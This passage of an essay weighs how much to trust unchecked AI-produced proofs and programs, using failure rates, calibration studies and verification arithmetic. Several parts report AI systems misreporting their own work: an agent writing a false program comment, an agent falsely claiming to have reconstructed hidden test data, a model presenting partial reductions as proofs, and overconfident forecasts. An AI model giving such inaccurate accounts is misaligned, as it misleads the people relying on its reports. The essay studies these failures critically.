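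The low figure for Peng and colleagues comes from 131 failed evaluations in 90 runs. Sixty runs tested 90 programs each, and the other 30 tested up to 180 each, so the total is between 5,400 and 10,800 programs, probably near the upper end.

### From high failure rates to distrust

The argument for distrust has three steps:

1. Most novel candidates are wrong before anyone filters them.
2. An output that nobody has checked is a draw from the same pool.
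3. An unchecked novel output is therefore probably wrong.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who built FunSearch, accept much of this. They write that solving an open problem takes ideas that are both new and verifiably correct, and that this is very hard for language models, which "tend to confabulate", or hallucinate, and otherwise tend not to get beyond existing results. In their view, confabulation hinders the use of these models in scientific discovery, which is why FunSearch pairs its model with an evaluator.

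Feng and colleagues are more concerned that a language model can easily produce candidate solutions, while few experts can judge them and each judgment takes a lot of time. The team could not have read a response to every one of the 700 Erdős problems. On this view, a mathematician can reasonably ignore an unchecked proof without believing it is false, because reading it would take time from work that is more likely to succeed.

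The FunSearch team argues for a filter, and Feng and colleagues expect the balance between the benefits and the effort of checking to improve. Neither team concludes that people should disbelieve every unchecked output.

The third step follows from the first two. If 90% of a pool is wrong, a random draw from it has a 90% chance of being wrong. It is less clear what "wrong" means in the first step and whether an unchecked output is a random draw.

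### Whether most candidates are wrong

In program search, most discarded candidates may be valid but inferior. In LACE, about 28% of the offspring of valid programs were invalid, about 16% beat their parents, and the remaining 56% or so worked but did not improve on their parents. Roughly two in three of the offspring that failed to improve were therefore working programs.

Peng and colleagues found a similar gap. Their agents submitted 215 programs after reading programs from other islands. Of these, 169 beat the best score on the agent's own island, but only 29 beat the best score in the whole run. Some of the 169 were not new, since 36 of the 215 submissions were exact copies of a program the agent had read. Very few programs in these experiments failed to run, but new records were still uncommon.

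Whether a working program is "wrong" depends on what someone claims about it. A random working program from FunSearch's cap set search outputs a cap set, but almost certainly not the largest known one. The discard rate is a reason to doubt that the output is the largest known cap set, but not that it is a cap set.

This objection is much weaker for proofs, because a proof with a gap does not establish its theorem, while a weak packing is still a valid packing. The closest equivalent to a valid but inferior program is a correct proof of a less interesting statement, like the 50 answers Aletheia gave to problems it had misread. Its 137 flawed responses were mathematically wrong.

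People also discard most of their ideas before they publish. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own work finding the right statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. A mathematician who works this way presumably drops many candidate lemmas that readers never see. A high discard rate therefore does not make the surviving results suspect.

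But the comparison does not show that a machine's unchecked output deserves the trust people give a colleague's paper. A colleague has normally worked through the argument before sharing it and will lose standing if it is wrong. A fair comparison would have the same referees grade finished papers by people and by AI systems on equally hard problems. First Proof graded only AI systems, so it provides no human error rate.

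Human results may be more reliably novel than AI results. Feng and colleagues write that, in their experience, human results very rarely turn out to be already known the way AI solutions to Erdős problems have.

### Whether an unchecked output is a random draw

A candidate in a program search is a proposal to be tested rather than a considered answer. Romera-Paredes and colleagues could use a fast model and sample it for variety because the evaluator easily removed bad proposals. The failure rate of such a search can't be used to estimate how often a stronger model is wrong after long reasoning, just as the quality of a brainstorming list can't be used to judge a final report.

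The measurements support this objection for program search. It doesn't apply to the errors of Aletheia or the First Proof systems, because those appeared in finished answers. It also doesn't apply if someone takes a proposal out of the search and presents it as a result. For example, the only support for a program from the middle of a FunSearch run is its score.

A related objection is that a finished answer has usually passed the system's own checks, so it comes from a better pool than the raw candidates. The second round of First Proof offers some evidence for this. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes the entry from ETH Zurich and Aarhus and compares it with a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro. On the nine problems compared, ProofCouncil returned eight papers, and referees accepted six and rejected two. The single request solved four.

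About 25% of ProofCouncil's finished papers failed, compared with 56% for the single request. The sample is tiny, and ProofCouncil also used more computing on each problem, so checking may explain only part of the difference. The single request cost about $12 per problem.

Internal checks probably make an output more likely to be correct than a raw candidate, but how much more depends on the checker. Aletheia's checker accepted at least 21.5% of wrong answers, so a system's own verification is weak evidence that its proof is correct.

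Failure rates also fall with stronger models and better tools, so an old rate can be too pessimistic. First Proof held a third round in October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* gives the results:

- ProofCouncil: 9 correct
- GPT-6 Astra: 7 correct
- MerLean: 4 correct
- Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5: 3 correct
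- Humanize, which uses openly available models: 0 correct

ProofCouncil had solved six problems in the previous round. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed, so the apparent rapid progress may not be real. Scores within the third round are better evidence, since all five systems faced the same problems. They ranged from nine correct answers to none, so there was no single error rate for "AI proofs" even in one month. Some of the difference may come from web access, which the organisers allowed for only the first three systems in the list.

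Stronger models may not make a typical claim more reliable, because their users may turn to harder problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten First Proof problems but only two of Bloom's 68 conjectures. If its users mostly try problems like Bloom's, most of their attempts will still fail. Whether those failures reach other people as false proofs depends on how well the system detects them.

### Whether a model's confidence separates right from wrong

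If models could tell which of their new results were right, readers could trust the results a model was confident in and ignore the rest. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of this ability, forecasting success before an attempt, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, was asked for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. It had to choose conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Half were to be relatively unknown and half somewhat known to specialists. On 12 August 2026 the model estimated its chance of success on each conjecture. It then worked on them until 1 September with web access, mathematical software and several copies of itself, some of which acted as reviewers.

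Of the thirteen conjectures that were excluded, eight had already been solved before the forecasts and five had unclear or faulty statements. The average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found nine (10.3%).

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
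| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored about 0.093, though nobody knew the success rate in advance.

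The forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75% were solved (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%).

Even the ranking result is uncertain, because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 91% for the 71% figure. The true uncertainty is larger because some conjectures were closely related. One argument settled two linked problems, and another settled three.

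Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. It gave one problem about minimal surfaces a 90% chance, but its approach ended at a set of inequalities it could not prove. It was also unreliable about novelty. Of the eight conjectures that already had solutions, it originally listed five as open.

These forecasts don't measure the system's confidence in a finished proof, and it did much better once it had tried the problems. It ended 75 of the 100 attempts without claiming a solution. It produced 11 answers on the 92 conjectures that were open at the time of the forecasts. Nine settled the intended problem, and the other two worked because the written statements left out conditions.

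Of the model's final answers, 82% were right in the intended sense, even though its forecasts had been far too high. That figure covers answers that had passed a review by a separate copy of the model, so it does not measure how often a first draft was wrong. The researchers later backed these answers with Lean proofs, but some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's mathematical library cannot yet express.

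Siege's performance in the third round of First Proof is a similar example. It declined to submit anything for five of the ten problems, and three of its five submissions were correct. Under that round's rules, a wrong solution could lose points, while a blank or an openly partial answer scored zero. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, so at least four of the five that Siege left blank were solvable. Siege left seven problems unsolved in total, but someone reading only its submissions would have seen just two unsuccessful papers.

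Much of the evidence about models' confidence in answers they have already written comes from easier questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' expressed confidence in right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The models were also more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model.

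This bias suggests that a model should review a proof in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it. Aletheia's separate Verifier follows the same idea, but its high error rate shows that separation is not enough.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, looked at the probability a language model assigns to each piece of text it writes, a signal that does not depend on asking the model. On mathematical questions, these probabilities were often very high for individual pieces, but over the whole answer they differed slightly but consistently between right and wrong answers. Standard corrections turned them into much more accurate estimates of how likely an answer was to be right, for the same kind of question. The corrections often carried over unevenly to other datasets and models. This is a serious limit for open problems, which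 have few verified answers to learn a correction from.

A more direct test is to record a model's confidence in each research-level proof before anyone else judges it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) does this for 398 problems in theoretical computer science. It compares the confidence with whether a verifier accepts the proof, so its calibration error includes both the model's misjudgments and any mistakes by the verifier.

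Running a test can be much more informative than asking for a confidence level. In one bin-packing run by Peng and colleagues, an agent tested its new rule on problems it had generated, and the rule used 5.4% to 5.7% more bins than a theoretical minimum. On the evaluator's hidden problems, the rule used 5.39% more, so the agent's own test was a good predictor of the result.

The same agent got a simpler fact wrong when it wrote in a program comment that one procedure had produced the rule's numerical values. It had used another. The evaluator tests only what the program does, so the false comment did not affect the score.

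In another run, an agent claimed to have reconstructed the hidden test problems from a particular random seed. Only 1.1% of its item sizes matched, while random guesses among the possible sizes, whole numbers from 20 to 100, would match about 1.2% of the time. A person who trusted the agent's statements because its programs worked would have believed both errors.

### What announcements leave out

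Tao complained in a 2026 lecture about unannounced failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". Tao also listed three other gaps in the evidence: how many attempts were made and what they cost, how much guidance humans gave, and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, a model settled nine open conjectures in three weeks but failed on 78 other problems that it had picked as ones it was likely to solve. An announcement of only the nine solutions would be true and impressive, but it would omit how often the model failed.

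Unreported failures distort estimates of a system's ability, but they do not necessarily make an announced result less credible. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model for a proof of a different open problem. Five proofs are right and get posted, 50 are wrong but convincing enough to post, and the other 945 are too poor to post. Most of the 55 posted proofs are wrong, but 9% are right, compared with 0.5% of all 1,000.

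If a model attempts 1,000 proofs and people post only the five that Lean accepts, every proof the public sees is right. The 995 failures matter to someone deciding whether to try the model, but they are no reason to doubt the five.

Selecting results by the attention they attract can also favour ones that are not new. Feng and colleagues list four Erdős problems, numbers 281, 333, 397 and 1026, for which people announced AI-assisted work as novel before someone found earlier solutions. The AI's argument for problem 281 did differ from the published one. Problem 333 briefly drew attention on social media as a success for GPT-5.2 Pro, until Feng's team pointed out that the literature already contained the answer. On Tao's advice, their own paper prominently reports its 68.5% error rate.

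Selective samples can also make AI systems look worse than they are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses 16 papers from the second round of First Proof, 13 of which (81%) were flawed. The sample is suitable for testing proof checkers, but 81% would be a misleading estimate of the systems' error rate in that round, because the sample leaves out one system's papers and all those on which the referees disagreed.

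### How much checking a claim should get

Before a claim is checked, the base rate is often the best guide to whether checking is worthwhile. If a check takes C hours and a right answer is worth V hours, checking is worthwhile on average when p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance that the answer is right. At Aletheia's 6.5% rate of correctly answering the intended problem, five-hour checks take about 77 hours per useful answer, compared with less than six hours at a rate of 90%.

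The relevant base rate comes from similar systems working on similar problems. Khaitan and colleagues' model settled about 10% of the conjectures it chose for itself, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family, resolved none of the 68 that Bloom chose for their difficulty. A single rate for "AI mathematics" would be wrong for both sets. The two tests also differed in budget and in how the model had to present its proofs.

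A low p is a reason to start with the easiest test that could expose an error. That may mean running a program on a few new inputs, or checking a proof by looking up the theorem that its hardest step depends on, since both Aletheia and the First Proof systems cited results that their sources did not contain.

Passing a check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by s/f, where s is the share of right candidates the check accepts and f is the share of wrong ones it accepts. After a weak check, the chance that a candidate is right still depends largely on the base rate, while after a strict one it is high even if the base rate is low. The table compares a checker that multiplies the odds by 4.7, the most that Aletheia's could have achieved, with a hypothetical check that accepts every right candidate and one in 100 million wrong ones.

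| Share of candidates that are right | Share right after the weak check | Share right after the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | More than 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | More than 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | More than 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 99% |

Once a result has passed the strict check, a reader hardly needs to know whether the system was right half the time or once in a thousand attempts. The earlier failures show how much work the search took, but they aren't a reason to doubt the result.

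The Jacobian conjecture is a good example. It concerns maps that send each point in space to another point using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

Adamczewski and Bloom note that on 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said it had been found with Claude Fable 5. A reader can check such a counterexample without trusting the model by calculating the determinant, confirming that it is a nonzero constant, and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. The number of earlier failed attempts does not affect this check.

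All this assumes that the check is independent of the search, unlike a score that the system has optimized over thousands of attempts.

After an output passes a check, the base rate still applies to every question the check did not address. Nine of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia answered as intended already had solutions, so even a Lean proof for another forgotten problem on the same list would need a literature search before anyone called it new.
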